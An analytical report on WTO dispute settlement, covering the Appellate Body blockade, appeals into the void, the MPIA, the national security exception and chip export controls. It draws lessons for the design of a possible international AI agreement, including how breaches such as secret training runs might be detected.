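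Davis tried to measure this selection effect using the US government's yearly report on foreign barriers to American exports. She coded what happened to 328 barriers listed from 1995 to 2004 in nine large trading partners. The United States took 41 of them to the WTO and only negotiated about the other 287. The reports recorded progress on 31 of the 41 WTO cases (76%) and 153 of the 287 others (53%).

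Because the barriers in the two groups may have differed in ways that affected the result, Davis compared each WTO case with similar barriers in the same country that had not gone to the WTO, taking account of features such as the size of the American industry and its political donations. A WTO complaint raised the likelihood of progress by an estimated 28 percentage points, with a margin of error from 11 to 44. This is better evidence that litigation helps than any of the compliance rates, because it includes similar barriers that were not litigated. But it relies on the US government's own account of progress, and it covers only complaints by the United States, which has a great deal of bargaining power. Davis expects weaker countries to gain more from going to the WTO, but had no data to test this.

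Litigation may also prevent breaches, an effect the figures don't capture. A Japanese agriculture official told Davis that he had studied the ruling on American cotton subsidies closely because Japan was introducing new payments to its own farmers. Joshua Bolten, a former general counsel of the US trade office, said officials would tell Congress "with a wink" that a bill was vulnerable to a WTO challenge.

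Whether a breach reaches a panel also depends on which members it harms. Least developed countries brought only one of the 623 disputes that Hoekman and colleagues recorded. Reich found a fairly strong correlation between the size of a member's economy and the number of complaints it files. Income per person mattered less, so even rich countries with small economies rarely complain. Israel, for example, had never brought a case, and Reich thinks it would be very reluctant to sue the United States or the EU, its main trading partners. He also cites research suggesting that donor governments tend to give less aid to countries that bring disputes against them.

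## A case history: how the appeal court stopped working

Before December 2019, a losing government could delay a WTO ruling but could not stop it from taking legal effect. Now it can stop a ruling by appealing to the Appellate Body, which has no judges left to hear the case because the United States blocked new appointments year after year.

### How one member closed the court

The Appellate Body's seven judges served four-year terms, which WTO members could renew once. The United States has refused all new appointments since 2017. The court shrank as the judges' terms ran out, and on 11 December 2019 it fell below the three judges it needed to hear an appeal. The last judge left in November 2020.

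Other members keep asking to start choosing new judges. On 24 February 2026 the United States blocked the request for the 95th time (Kanth 2026, *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional*). The 100th refusal came on 25 September (Law360, *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time*), and the 102nd on 24 November, when Colombia presented the proposal on behalf of 132 members (WTO 2026, *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States*).

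One objection is enough to keep a seat on the court empty, because members appoint judges by ordinary consensus, even though they adopt rulings by negative consensus. The dispute rules require members to fill vacancies as they arise, and Colombia regularly reminds the United States of this duty, but nobody can enforce it.

A panel report takes effect only when members adopt it, and under the dispute rules they cannot do so while an appeal against it is pending. An appeal to a court without judges stays pending indefinitely, so a losing government can block a report just by filing a notice of appeal. This restores the veto that governments had under GATT.

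The drafters seem to have protected rulings from being blocked but overlooked that a member could block appointments. An AI agreement between two rivals would have the same weakness if both had to approve every inspector or arbitrator, and it would be easier to exploit with only two parties.

### What the United States objects to

The American complaints predate the blockade, and several are based on the text of the dispute rules. Pahis's *Appeals after the Appellate Body* lists three procedural complaints, which the US Trade Representative set out at length in a 2020 report.

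The first concerns delay. The judges often missed their 90-day limit, but panels overran their own deadlines by much more, so the appeal court was not the main cause.

The United States also complained that the judges reviewed panels' findings of fact, although appeals are limited to questions of law. Fact and law are hard to separate in trade cases. What an American statute requires officials to do looks like a question of fact to an international court, but whether that requirement breaks a treaty is a question of law.

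The third objection was that the judges gave advisory opinions, meaning rulings on points they did not need to decide in order to settle the dispute. The judges had a partial defence, because the dispute rules required them to address every legal issue the parties raised on appeal.

The most serious complaint is about precedent. WTO rulings bind only the parties to the dispute, and only the members acting together can adopt a binding interpretation of the agreements. According to the United States, the Appellate Body treated its earlier rulings as binding on everyone and so created obligations that no government had accepted. USTR's *U.S. Statements at the April 21, 2026, DSB Meeting* (2026) says the limits on the Appellate Body protect U.S. sovereignty by ensuring that the country does not become subject to rules "that the U.S. Congress has not approved". In October 2026 the United States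 listed 56 examples of overreach between 2000 and 2019.

The longest quarrel was over zeroing, a way of calculating anti-dumping duties. Dumping means selling a product abroad for less than its normal value, which is usually the price at home. Suppose a foreign mill charges US$1,000 a tonne at home and sells two tonnes in the United States, one for US$900 and one for US$1,100. Its average US price equals its home price, so on average it has not dumped. Under zeroing, officials count the US$100 shortfall on the first tonne but treat the US$100 surplus on the second as zero. They find US$100 of dumping on US$2,000 of sales, so the mill faces a 5% duty.

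Mexico challenged the practice in a case about stainless steel. It argued that panels should follow the Appellate Body's earlier rulings on the same issue, since the dispute system is supposed to provide "security and predictability". The United States replied that governments had never agreed to a system of precedent when they negotiated the WTO. In 2008 the judges sided with Mexico, adding that panels should depart from earlier rulings only for "cogent reasons". The United States missed the 30 April 2009 deadline for complying and reached a partial settlement almost four years later. An American steel industry group had urged the government to ignore the ruling, arguing that only negotiation could change members' obligations.

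Both sides have a reasonable case. Exporters need to know what the rules mean, so they need a court that answers the same question consistently. In 25 years the Appellate Body never entirely overruled one of its decisions, and governments cite earlier rulings whenever it helps their arguments. But a government that believes the judges have misread a treaty has almost no remedy, because correcting them requires the agreement of the whole membership, including the members that won the case.

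### Testing the complaint about precedent

Kucik and colleagues tested whether rulings that stretched precedent met more resistance. They classified about 5,600 uses of earlier decisions in Appellate Body reports from 1995 to 2015. In 77% of these, the judges followed a previous reading on a similar issue. In 10%, they extended one to a different rule or set of circumstances. About two-thirds of the reports that used precedent contained at least one extension.

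The researchers then compared the number of extensions with whether the losing government met its deadline in the same 158 adverse rulings. In their main model, the predicted chance of complying on time was 0.51 when the report contained no extensions and 0.23 when it contained about seven. The margins of error are wide, at 0.41 to 0.62 and 0.03 to 0.43 respectively. A different type of model gave a smaller drop, from 0.49 to 0.29. Among governments that did comply, the predicted delay rose from 181 days to 612.

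These estimates allow for the relative size of the two economies, the number of third parties, whether the case was about dumping, and whether the government had to change a law. The result held when the researchers also corrected for the possibility that only the most contentious cases reach the appeal stage.

It is still a correlation. Judges are probably more likely to extend a precedent when a case raises new and difficult questions, and governments may find rulings in such cases harder to comply with whatever the judges write. A long dispute with many claims also offers more opportunities for extensions. Kucik and colleagues offer some evidence against these explanations. The number of precedents that the judges merely followed, which should also be high in long cases, had no statistically significant effect. But that effect was also negative and only narrowly missed the usual threshold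 for significance, so length or difficulty could account for part of the result. Deciding what counts as an extension also takes judgement.

The study is also less informative about the blockade than about compliance, because its data end in 2015, before the United States began refusing all appointments. If anger over precedent caused the blockade, the United States should have reacted to extensions more strongly than other members did. The study estimated that it had, but the difference was too uncertain to count as a finding. India, Japan, Chile, Australia and the EU had all objected to particular extensions, but none tried to close the court.

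### Other explanations

Anti-dumping losses are an obvious alternative explanation. Up to 2015 the United States lost about twice as many cases as a defendant as the EU did, and many of them concerned duties that protect politically powerful industries such as steel. According to Kucik and colleagues, it complied on time with 38% of anti-dumping rulings that did not extend precedent and with 18% of those that did. Its compliance rate across all cases was near the WTO average, so the type of case mattered even when a ruling did not extend precedent. Precedent and anti-dumping are hard to separate as causes because the dispute over zeroing involved both. Rulings on other subjects also hurt the United States. St. James, in *WTO Appeals Paralysis Weakens Global Agricultural Trade Enforcement*, mentions Brazil's successful challenges to American cotton subsidies and export credit guarantees.

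The United States had more to gain than other members from disabling the court because it was in court far more often. Its loss rate does not explain much, since as a defendant it lost 87% of its cases, a slightly lower share than other members.

A second possible cause is China. American officials now argue that the WTO cannot deal with an economy in which the state directs so much industry. In a January 2026 statement, USTR called the existing rules "inadequate" for handling excess capacity in sectors such as energy technology. If the rules cannot restrain Chinese subsidies, the United States has less reason to accept a court that strikes down its responses to them.

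China's rise is probably a better explanation for why the United States has not come back than for why it left. The zeroing cases that hardened American opinion included complaints by Mexico, Japan and the EU, and Brazil brought the cotton case. Of the eight panel reports that the United States appealed between 2020 and 2022, three were victories for China, and Canada, South Korea, Norway, Switzerland and Türkiye won one each.

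Some commentators blame a populist turn against free trade. Kucik and colleagues reply that the trouble started earlier, and the blockade has continued under three successive administrations from both parties. None of these explanations excludes the others. For the design of a new agreement, the cause may matter less than how little the United States gave up by the blockade, since it has kept its seat in every committee and its right to bring cases.

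### Appeals into the void

Pahis counted 25 panel reports issued from 2020 to the end of 2022. Governments blocked 18 of them by appealing to the defunct appeal court. Defendants filed 17 of those appeals. China filed the other after losing its complaint against American safeguard duties on solar panels.

The rules favor respondents whichever side loses, as Pahis points out. A respondent that loses can block the ruling by appealing, but a complainant that loses gains nothing by appealing, because nobody can reverse the ruling.

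| Member that appealed | Appeals, 2020–2022 | Winner or opponent |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 8 | China (3), Canada, South Korea, Norway, Switzerland, Türkiye |
| India | 3 | Australia, Brazil, Guatemala |
| China | 1 | United States |
| European Union | 1 | Russia |
| Indonesia | 1 | European Union |
| Morocco | 1 | Tunisia |
| Pakistan | 1 | United Arab Emirates |
| Saudi Arabia | 1 | Qatar |
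| South Korea | 1 | Japan |

Governments appealed about 90% of the last 105 panel reports before the court closed, and 80% of reports in 2020–2022, counting the two appeals that went to arbitration. They did not become more inclined to appeal, but an appeal that used to delay the outcome by a few months now ends the case.

By July 2026, more than 30 appeals had been filed with the defunct court, according to *Into the Void* (Naidu, 2026). Naidu, who works for the South Centre, reports that more than half came from developing countries, a group that includes China and South Korea in this count. The United States made these appeals possible, but both developed and developing countries have filed them, including some that vote each month to restore the court.

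Some losing governments use the possibility of an appeal as leverage. The panel report in China's case against Türkiye's measures on electric vehicles came out on 28 July 2026. The two governments have repeatedly asked the other members to postpone adopting it, most recently until 17 December, while they negotiate. India and Taiwan have a similar arrangement over tariffs on technology products. The winner has a reason to accept less than the panel gave it, since the loser can appeal if the talks fail.

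### The appeal over clean energy tax credits

The US Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 gives tax credits to companies that build wind farms, solar plants and other clean energy projects. A project earns a bonus if all of its structural steel and iron comes from the United States, along with a share of its manufactured components that rises from 40% to 55%. China complained in March 2024 that the bonus was a subsidy for choosing domestic over imported goods, which WTO rules prohibit outright.

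The United States did not dispute this. Its only defence was an exception for measures that protect public morals, and it argued that Chinese industrial policy offended American ideas of fair competition. The panel reviewed what ministers and senators had said about the law and found that they had discussed energy security, supply chains and factory jobs, but not morals. It also noted that a project built with foreign steel still got the basic credit and lost only the bonus, which was hard to reconcile with the idea that using the steel was immoral. The steel rule also excluded Japan, Canada and the EU, though the defence concerned only Chinese policy.

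On 30 January 2026 the panel ruled for China and recommended that the United States withdraw the bonus credits by 1 October, as ARY News reported in *WTO panel backs China in case against US clean energy subsidies*. The US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, called the ruling "absurd". The United States appealed on 23 February and the next day blocked the appointment of judges who could have heard the appeal, so the October date had no legal force.

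Naidu describes the programme ruled against as worth hundreds of billions of dollars. This is a slight overstatement, because the estimates she cites, which start at US$825 billion, cover all of the law's clean energy support over ten years, while the ruling concerned only the bonuses for American content.

Her stronger point is that other treaty exceptions, such as the one for conserving natural resources, would have been more plausible defences, but using them would have required the Trump administration to defend its predecessor's climate policy. A government that can appeal into the void does not need a good argument. Other members then learn less from the panel process about what the rules mean, because one side is no longer trying very hard to win.

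The EU has done the same thing. A panel ruled in October 2025 that the EU's duties on Indonesian stainless steel broke WTO rules, and both sides appealed in November. The EU said it had repeatedly asked Indonesia to accept arbitration instead.

### The MPIA

Arbitration has been the main substitute for the court. In April 2020, 19 members, counting the EU as one, set up the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA). They relied on a little-used article of the dispute rules that lets two governments settle a case by arbitration if both agree. MPIA members agree to arbitration before they know which side of a dispute they will be on. Pahis argues that this timing is essential because the loser has no reason to agree once a panel has ruled.

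When either side wants to appeal, three arbitrators hear the case. They serve in rotation, as Appellate Body members did, and come from a standing pool of ten whom the participants choose by consensus. The award binds the parties without a vote by the other members, and the usual rules on compliance periods and retaliation apply to it.

The participants designed the procedure to address several of the American complaints. The arbitrators are to rule within 90 days, deal only with questions of law, and address only the issues necessary to resolve the dispute. They can limit the length of submissions and hearings to meet the deadline. In the first two appeals that governments took to arbitration, the arbitrators finished on time and did not obviously reopen the facts. Pahis is less sure that they confined themselves to the necessary issues.

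The United States has still not joined. That suggests its main objection was not about deadlines or other procedural matters, which were fairly easy to fix.

By September 2026, 62 WTO members had joined the MPIA, including all 27 EU countries, according to The Brussels Times' *EU welcomes Cambodia to WTO arbitration scheme* (2026). Other members include China, Japan, the United Kingdom, Canada, Brazil, Mexico and Australia. Non-members include the United States, India, Indonesia, South Korea and Türkiye. The European Commission says participants account for 60.4% of world trade, but the arrangement works only when both sides of a dispute are in it, so the share of trade it protects is presumably smaller. Between 2020 and 2022, three participants, the EU, China and Pakistan, appealed to the defunct Appellate Body in disputes with non-members.

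The first award came on 19 December 2022. Colombia had put anti-dumping duties on frozen chips from Belgium, Germany and the Netherlands, and the EU complained. A panel found, among other things, that Colombian officials should not have opened the investigation on the evidence they had, which used British prices in place of prices in the exporting countries. Colombia appealed on 6 October, and the arbitrators issued their 39-page award less than eleven weeks later. The two sides then disagreed about whether Colombia had complied, and *Some MPIA Updates* (2025) reported that the case was before a compliance panel.

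The second award came in July 2025. The EU had objected to orders by Chinese courts that stopped companies from pursuing patent cases in other countries. A panel sided with China, but the arbitrators reversed it, according to IPKat's *The WTO's Tale of Two Dispute Systems*. This case is better evidence than the first that the arrangement can work between large powers, because China had won before the panel and could have kept that win by staying out of the MPIA.

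The arrangement has produced only two awards in more than five years, but this does not mean that it has failed. Where governments had agreed to arbitrate, through the MPIA or a separate deal, the losing defendant appealed in only two of five cases in 2020–2022. In the others it accepted the panel report or settled. Five cases are too few to prove much, but they are consistent with governments appealing less when they risk losing again. Canada and China have since notified the WTO that they would use the MPIA for appeals in two early-stage disputes.

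Legal scholars disagree about whether the arbitrators have answered the American objections in substance. The WTO's anti-dumping agreement requires panels to accept a national authority's decision if it rests on one of several permissible readings of the rules, and the United States has long said that the Appellate Body ignored this requirement. The arbitrators in the Colombian case interpreted the clause in a new way. *No Small Fry* (2026) argues that their interpretation rests on incompatible claims and offers no workable answer to the American concerns about zeroing.

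### Reform talks and the Yaoundé conference

In June 2022 ministers agreed to have a working dispute system by the end of 2024. Trade β Blog's *TIMELINE* (2026), by Wolfe and the journalist Peter Ungphakorn, records the talks that followed. A Guatemalan diplomat, Marco Molina, ran them from February 2023 until his government reportedly dismissed him a year later. In July 2023 the United States circulated a paper that contained no proposals. Usha Dwarka-Canabady, who took over in May 2024, made some progress on helping developing countries use the system, but members missed the deadline. By September 2026 nobody had reported any further movement.

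Ministers met again in Yaoundé, Cameroon, from 26 to 30 March 2026. They spent a day on WTO reform and agreed on nothing meaningful. The MPIA's members issued a statement there calling on others to join. Afterwards the chair of the General Council appointed people to lead talks on other parts of the reform agenda and left dispute settlement to a separate track. Naidu thinks the separation suits the EU, which will discuss the court only when conditions are "right" and wants new limits on subsidies first. African and least developed members want the court restored soon, whatever happens to the rest of the agenda.

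In April 2026 the United States said that members should first consider whether a reformed system is possible at all, which leaves little to negotiate. Petter Ølberg, the Norwegian ambassador who had led the wider reform talks before Yaoundé, was not really optimistic about the WTO's negotiations that autumn. "Are we stuck? Yes," he said, according to Trade β Blog's *WTO members regroup in struggle to revive negotiations after long hiatus* (2026).

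Members did hold information sessions on dispute reform that autumn. The one on 27 October dealt partly with making panel reports final. This would end appeals into the void without reviving the court that the United States dislikes, but it would leave nobody to correct a panel's mistakes, and governments that now use the veto would have to agree to give it up. Brazil has suggested a smaller step, a political promise not to appeal into the void. This would need no treaty change, but a government could break the promise in a case where it mattered.

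Sumana and Van den Bossche (2025), in *The MPIA and the Future of WTO Dispute Settlement*, expect the Appellate Body to remain inactive for years. They conclude that many of the ideas in the reform talks would weaken appeals rather than improve them. Van den Bossche is a former Appellate Body judge, so he may view it favorably.

### Why governments still file cases

Governments filed about seven complaints a year from 2020 to 2022, compared with an average of 24 a year in the WTO's first 25 years. The number has since recovered slightly, to 10 in 2024 and 13 in 2025, the most since 2019, and six of the 2025 complaints were about the Trump administration's tariffs, according to *2025 Had the Most WTO Complaints Since 2019* (2026).

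These complaints can still end in a binding ruling if both sides belong to the MPIA or the loser chooses not to appeal. The EU let a panel report on its palm oil rules take effect in 2025 and amended the rules in April 2026, although Indonesia was still seeking permission to retaliate. But 14 of the 22 disputes begun in 2020–2022 involved at least one member outside the MPIA, so the complainants knew they might win without getting an enforceable ruling.

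Complainants may want the finding itself, because an outside panel's ruling that a measure is illegal can help a government negotiate with the other side or show its own exporters what it has done for them. Panels also still rely on the Appellate Body's case law, as IISD's *Unappealable but not Unappealing* notes, so complainants can predict fairly well what a panel will decide.

In November 2026, Brazil became the latest member to ask for a panel, over American duties of 25% and 12.5% that apply to most of its exports to the United States. The United States blocked the request, as a defendant may do once. If Brazil asks again, it will get a panel unless every member opposes one. If Brazil wins, the United States can block the ruling by appealing to the Appellate Body, which no longer functions.

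## Legal rulings on national security

A government that expects to lose a WTO case can block the ruling by appealing to the Appellate Body, which no longer functions. Some governments also argue that they don't have to justify national security measures to a panel. They rely on Article XXI of the GATT, a security exception that dates from 1947.

Under the first part of the article, no government has to disclose information if it considers disclosure contrary to its essential security interests. The last part covers action under the United Nations Charter, such as sanctions. The disputes are about the part in between, which lets a member take "any action which it considers necessary" to protect those interests. The action has to fall under one of three headings:

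- It relates to nuclear materials.
- It relates to trade in arms, or in other goods that directly or indirectly supply a military establishment.
- It is "taken in time of war or other emergency in international relations".

The WTO agreements on services and intellectual property contain almost the same clause.

### Who decides

The United States reads the words "which it considers" as applying to everything that follows, so each government decides for itself whether there is an emergency and what to do about it. It accepts that members can set up a panel in such a case, but says the panel cannot make findings because it has no legal standard for judging a government's view of its own security. Australia, Brazil and the European Union, among others, hold that a panel can review at least part of the claim.

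The American officials who drafted the clause in 1947 had the same argument among themselves. Some wanted each country to have the sole power to interpret it, while others feared that governments would use it to escape the whole agreement. The second group won a vote within the delegation. An American delegate then told the other countries that the exception should not be so broad that governments could adopt commercial measures "under the guise of security".

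Two years later, Czechoslovakia complained that American export licences discriminated against eastern Europe. Jaffe's *Export Controls Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade* (2026) recounts that the GATT's parties refused to examine the discrimination claim because the United States had relied on Article XXI. They rejected the complaint by 17 votes to one. The decision is the closest precedent for today's chip controls, but governments made it by vote, with very little legal reasoning.

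For decades afterwards no panel ruled on the clause. Under the GATT's consensus rule, a defendant could limit what a panel could examine. When Nicaragua complained about an American trade embargo in 1985, the United States agreed to a panel only on condition that it did not examine the security claim. The WTO's dispute rules took that power away from defendants.

### Russia's transit restrictions

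Ukraine brought the case that led to the first WTO ruling on national security. From January 2016, Russia made Ukrainian lorries and trains bound for Kazakhstan enter through Belarus instead of crossing the shared border. From July, it barred many of the goods they carried. Ukraine said Russia was punishing it for a trade agreement with the EU.

Russia did not defend the restrictions in detail. It referred to an emergency that began in 2014 but would not describe it, and put a "hypothetical question" to the panel about a country with unrest and refugees on its border. When the panel asked how closely this matched the facts, the Russian delegate pointed to Ukraine's own report for its trade policy review, which mentioned the annexation of Crimea and the fighting in the east. Ukraine objected that members may not use reviews in disputes. The panel allowed the reference because it served only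 to identify the events.

The panel's report, the WTO's *Russia – Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit* (2019), rejected the view that the clause is entirely self-judging. The three headings limit what a government may do, and they would have no purpose if each government could decide for itself whether its measure fell under one. The panel then applied a test with four steps:

1. There must be a war or another emergency in international relations. The panel decides this as a matter of fact. An emergency means armed conflict, latent armed conflict, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability in or around a state. Ordinary political and economic quarrels are not enough.
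2. The government must have acted during the emergency.
3. The government must say which essential security interests are at stake. It can choose them, provided it does so in good faith. The further the situation is from war, the more precise it has to be.
4. The measure must have a plausible connection with those interests.

If a national security measure passes a panel's review, only the government that imposed it decides whether it was necessary. In an ordinary trade case, the panel would ask whether a less restrictive measure would have worked.

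The panel found that Russia met the test. The UN General Assembly had recognised the situation as involving armed conflict, and the panel accepted Russia's vague description of its interests as "minimally satisfactory" in the circumstances. Russia therefore won the case, although the panel had rejected its argument, shared by the United States, that each member decides for itself whether the security exception applies. Members adopted the report on 26 April 2019, and Russia did not have to change anything.

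*Separating the Political from the Economic* (2021) calls the panel's assessment of plausibility circular. The criticism seems fair. Ukraine had evidence that the 2016 restrictions were a direct response to its EU agreement taking effect, which suggests a commercial quarrel. The panel replied that the decision to move closer to the EU was connected to the events that led to the emergency. On that reasoning, almost any Russian measure against Ukraine after 2014 would have been plausible as a security measure.

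### Saudi Arabia and the pirated broadcasts

The plausibility step had more effect in the next case. In June 2017 Saudi Arabia cut all ties with Qatar. A pirate channel called beoutQ then began showing sports broadcasts that belonged to beIN, a Qatari company. Qatar complained that Saudi Arabia had prevented beIN from hiring Saudi lawyers to protect its rights and had refused to prosecute the pirates.

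In June 2020 the panel applied the four steps to the matching security clause in the intellectual property agreement. It accepted that the break in relations was an emergency, and that preventing beIN from hiring Saudi lawyers was plausibly part of a policy of ending contact with Qataris. It did not accept this defence for the refusal to prosecute beoutQ, because the authorities could have acted against the pirates without dealing with Qatar, and the piracy also hurt rights holders from other countries.

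In July 2020, Saudi Arabia appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body, which could no longer hear cases. Saudi Arabia and Qatar restored relations in January 2021 and ended the dispute in April 2022, so the ruling never took effect. They reconciled for reasons that went well beyond the dispute over football broadcasts.

### American metals tariffs and Hong Kong's labels

In March 2018 the United States put tariffs of 25% on steel and 10% on aluminium, using a law that lets the president restrict imports that threaten national security. It argued that worldwide overcapacity was driving out the American producers its defence depended on. China, Switzerland and two US military allies, Norway and Türkiye, each brought a WTO case.

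*The Russia - Traffic in Transit Panel Report* (2019), a trade law blog post, predicted that the United States would probably not comply if it lost. It also suggested that an emergency might exist for the United States under the Russian panel's definition. On 9 December 2022, the panels found that there was no such emergency. They accepted that governments were concerned about overcapacity, but an emergency required critical or serious international tensions, so the tariffs broke WTO rules.

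The other ruling came twelve days later. After China imposed a national security law on Hong Kong in 2020, the United States required goods made there to be labelled "China". Hong Kong, a WTO member in its own right, complained. The panel took American concerns about human rights seriously, but it said an emergency meant a breakdown, or near-breakdown, in relations. It found no such emergency because the United States was still trading and cooperating with both Hong Kong and China.

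In January 2023 the United States appealed all five rulings to the Appellate Body, which had no members to hear them, and said it would keep both measures. These appeals are five of the eight American appeals that Pahis counted for 2020–2022. In June 2025 the United States doubled the steel tariff to 50%.

Without waiting for a ruling or WTO permission, China, the EU, Canada and others raised tariffs on American goods within months of the 2018 measures. Security claims can therefore lead to the uncontrolled retaliation that the dispute system was meant to prevent. The American delegate to the 1947 negotiations had described another possibility, saying that a country harmed by a legitimate security measure should still be able to seek some kind of redress. A government would then decide for itself what its security required, but might owe redress to the countries its measures harmed.

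Kim (2025) concludes that panels confine the exception to war or a complete severance of relations. This is stricter than the Russian panel's wording, which includes "heightened tension or crisis", but it matches the two situations panels have accepted. Kim argues that the American CHIPS Act, which subsidises domestic chip factories, would fail the test.

### China's complaint about chip controls

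In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of advanced chips, chipmaking machines, and items for supercomputers to China. China requested consultations on 12 December, three days after winning the steel case.

China's main claim is that the controls discriminate against it, because exporters need licences for China that they do not need, or can easily get, for other countries. It says American officials usually refuse licences for companies on the American restricted list, while newer rules presume approval for some other destinations. Another claim is that the controls are a prohibited restriction on exports. The controls also cover some goods that foreign companies make abroad with American technology.

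China also makes several smaller claims about procedure. It says the United States told certain chip companies to apply for licences before it had published the new requirements. It counts about 2,800 items on the American control list, compared with roughly 1,800 under international arrangements, and says a trader may have to follow as many as 29 steps. China calls the whole system a disguised restriction on trade, designed to preserve America's technological lead.

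The United States agreed to talk but replied that national security issues are "political matters not susceptible to review" by the WTO. Its trade office had already called the WTO "not the appropriate forum", according to *China starts WTO dispute against U.S. chip export curbs*. The United States let Taiwan join the talks, noting that Taiwanese companies had 26% of the world's chip revenue in 2021, but refused Russia because of its invasion of Ukraine.

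China has expanded its complaint three times, most recently in January 2025, but by April 2026 it had not taken the case to a panel, according to Jaffe. It has been able to request one since February 2023. China still objects to the controls, and in June 2026 its commerce ministry accused the United States of abusing them, as Xinhua's *China says US abuse of export controls disrupts global semiconductor industrial, supply chains* (2026) reports.

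China has not explained the delay, but it would gain little from a win, because the United States could block the ruling by appealing to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has no members to hear the case. A win could also be awkward for China, because a ruling that limited security controls would apply to the export licences it has required since 2023 for gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips.

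Jaffe considers the legal outcome "a surprisingly close call". No panel has ever decided whether export controls of this kind break the rule against discrimination. If one found a breach, the United States would struggle to show an emergency under the Hong Kong ruling, because it still trades heavily with China. The exception for military supplies looks more promising, since it does not require a war or crisis. The panel in the Russian case suggested that this exception needs a close and genuine link between the measure and its aim. The United States says the chips help China modernise its armed forces, but the controls also cover civilian buyers. A panel would have to decide how far the military aim justifies this, since the same chip can serve a hospital or a weapons laboratory.

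Other technology disputes have not settled the question. In 2019 Japan tightened controls on exports to South Korea of three chemicals used to make chips and screens. South Korea complained but withdrew the case in March 2023, before any ruling, as the two governments repaired relations. In June 2026 members set up a panel on India's solar subsidies and its tariffs on products such as phones and equipment for making flat screens, according to ChinaTechNews' *WTO to Review Chinese Complaint Over India’s Solar, IT Measures* (2026). China brought that case too, but it is an ordinary trade dispute. Third World Network reports that India defended the measures as consistent with its WTO obligations.

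### Notifying security measures

Members have to notify restrictions on exports as well as imports, even those they call security measures. In 1982 the GATT's parties decided that governments should inform each other "to the fullest extent possible" about measures taken under Article XXI. Governments may still withhold sensitive information, which gives them an excuse to disclose little. Ukraine pointed out in the transit case that Russia had notified none of its restrictions under this decision, but this did not affect the result.

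It is unclear whether the United States, China or other governments have notified their chip controls. In April 2023 China told the Goods Council that the United States, Japan and the Netherlands should notify a reported agreement to restrict exports of chipmaking equipment. Governments keep adding to their export control lists. Law360's *China Tightens Export Controls On AI, Biotech Technologies* reports that China will require registration before export for 40 more products, some of them in the AI sector.

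Missing notifications matter less for export controls than for subsidies. Exporters have to know the rules to follow them, so the rules are mostly public. Officials' decisions on individual licences are harder to see, and they determine how many chips China receives. A government could notify every regulation on time without disclosing that number.

### Disputes that never raise the exception

One reply is that security claims are rare. No panel interpreted Article XXI until 2019, when the WTO had already issued around 200 panel reports. Panels ruled on zeroing, cotton subsidies and meat labels without any party raising national security. The panel in the Russia case noted that governments had mostly kept the exception for armed conflicts and acute crises. Even the United States did not use the exception to defend its clean energy tax credits.

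Governments have invoked the exception more often since then. Of the 25 panel reports issued in 2020–2022, six dealt with it, although four of these concerned the same metals tariffs. In all six, the government invoking the exception lost at least in part and appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body, which was no longer functioning. The WTO's latest annual report lists growing use of security exceptions among its central reform challenges, according to MLex's *WTO complaints rose in 2025 as members pursue reform, annual report says* (2026).

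The trade record is also weak evidence of how often rivals would invoke national security under an AI agreement. Disputes over matters such as beef labels have little to do with the military, but governments would limit AI chips largely because they consider the chips a military matter. If the agreement copied Article XXI, either side could invoke that exception against almost any complaint.

Governments can also move a product from one category to the other. The United States, the EU and Japan challenged Chinese export limits on rare earths, tungsten and molybdenum in 2012. These materials have military uses, but China did not invoke the security exception. It lost in 2014 and removed its export quotas the following year. In April 2025 it introduced export licences for several rare earths, this time citing national security.

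## Theory: when reporting and retaliation can work

Political scientists have several theories that help explain why the WTO's methods work better for beef labels than for chip controls. Most come from research on legislatures, environmental treaties and arms control, but they fit the trade record fairly well.

### Police patrols and fire alarms

The US Congress cannot check every decision that federal agencies make. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) distinguishes two ways of finding the bad ones. In "police patrol" oversight, Congress examines a sample of an agency's work on its own initiative, to find violations and discourage new ones. In "fire alarm" oversight, Congress sets up procedures that let citizens and interest groups examine decisions, accuse an agency of ignoring the law, and seek a remedy from the agency, the courts or Congress.

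The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026) gives yearly hearings on agency budgets as an example of a patrol. Its example of a fire alarm is the 2014 scandal over waiting times at veterans' hospitals. Journalists and the Department of Veterans Affairs' inspector general reported the delays, and Congress then investigated and passed legislation.

Fire-alarm oversight takes less work for the legislature, because the people harmed by a violation do most of the searching. They also know their own business better than a visiting committee does.

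The trade policy review is the WTO's only real "police patrol", in which the organization itself looks for problems. For nearly everything else it relies on "fire alarms", or complaints from those affected, mostly exporters who run into a barrier and tell their governments. Reich used the same logic when he took the silence of a complainant that had won its case as a sign of compliance.

Fire-alarm oversight, which relies on affected parties to report violations, works only if somebody notices the harm, knows what caused it, and can get a government to act. Tariffs meet all three requirements. Subsidies often fail the second, because a company that loses a contract to a cheaper rival may not know that a state bank paid for the discount. The third is often not met in the poorest member countries, whose governments almost never bring cases.

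A secret AI training run would fail all three while it was under way. Some other AI breaches would prompt complaints, though not always in time. A developer that delayed a product for safety tests would have good reason to complain about a competitor that skipped them. Accident victims would complain too, but only afterward. Employees would know more than either, but an engineer in a government laboratory might risk prison by reporting a breach.

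If a breach causes no harm that outsiders would notice, someone has to look for it. Dai, who compares how treaties gather information on compliance, notes that the organisation behind the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty carries out both routine and special inspections. Neighbours would notice no harm from a country secretly diverting uranium until it had a weapon, so a system that relied on their complaints would detect the breach too late.

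### Two explanations of non-compliance

Once other governments have found a breach, the best response depends on why it happened. In *On Compliance*, Chayes and Chayes (1993) assume that governments generally tend to keep their treaties. Officials have little time to recalculate the costs and benefits of every obligation, so they follow the existing rule. Each government also helped write the treaty, after its own ministries had argued over what they wanted, so it usually serves that government's interests at least in part. Officials also tend to accept that law binds them.

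Chayes and Chayes think governments usually break treaties because the text is unclear, they lack the staff or money to carry out their promises, or the promised changes take years, and rarely because they set out to cheat. They cite a survey of two centuries of American foreign policy by the political scientist Robert Keohane, which found only forty cases of theoretical interest in which the United States faced a serious question of whether to keep an inconvenient commitment.

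They therefore recommend clearer rules, practical help, more openness, and better ways of settling disagreements. They consider military and economic sanctions costly, hard to organise and of doubtful value. They also think that a treaty needs only an "acceptable" level of compliance, and that this level depends on what the treaty protects. In this view, a few late reports on import licensing don't threaten the WTO.

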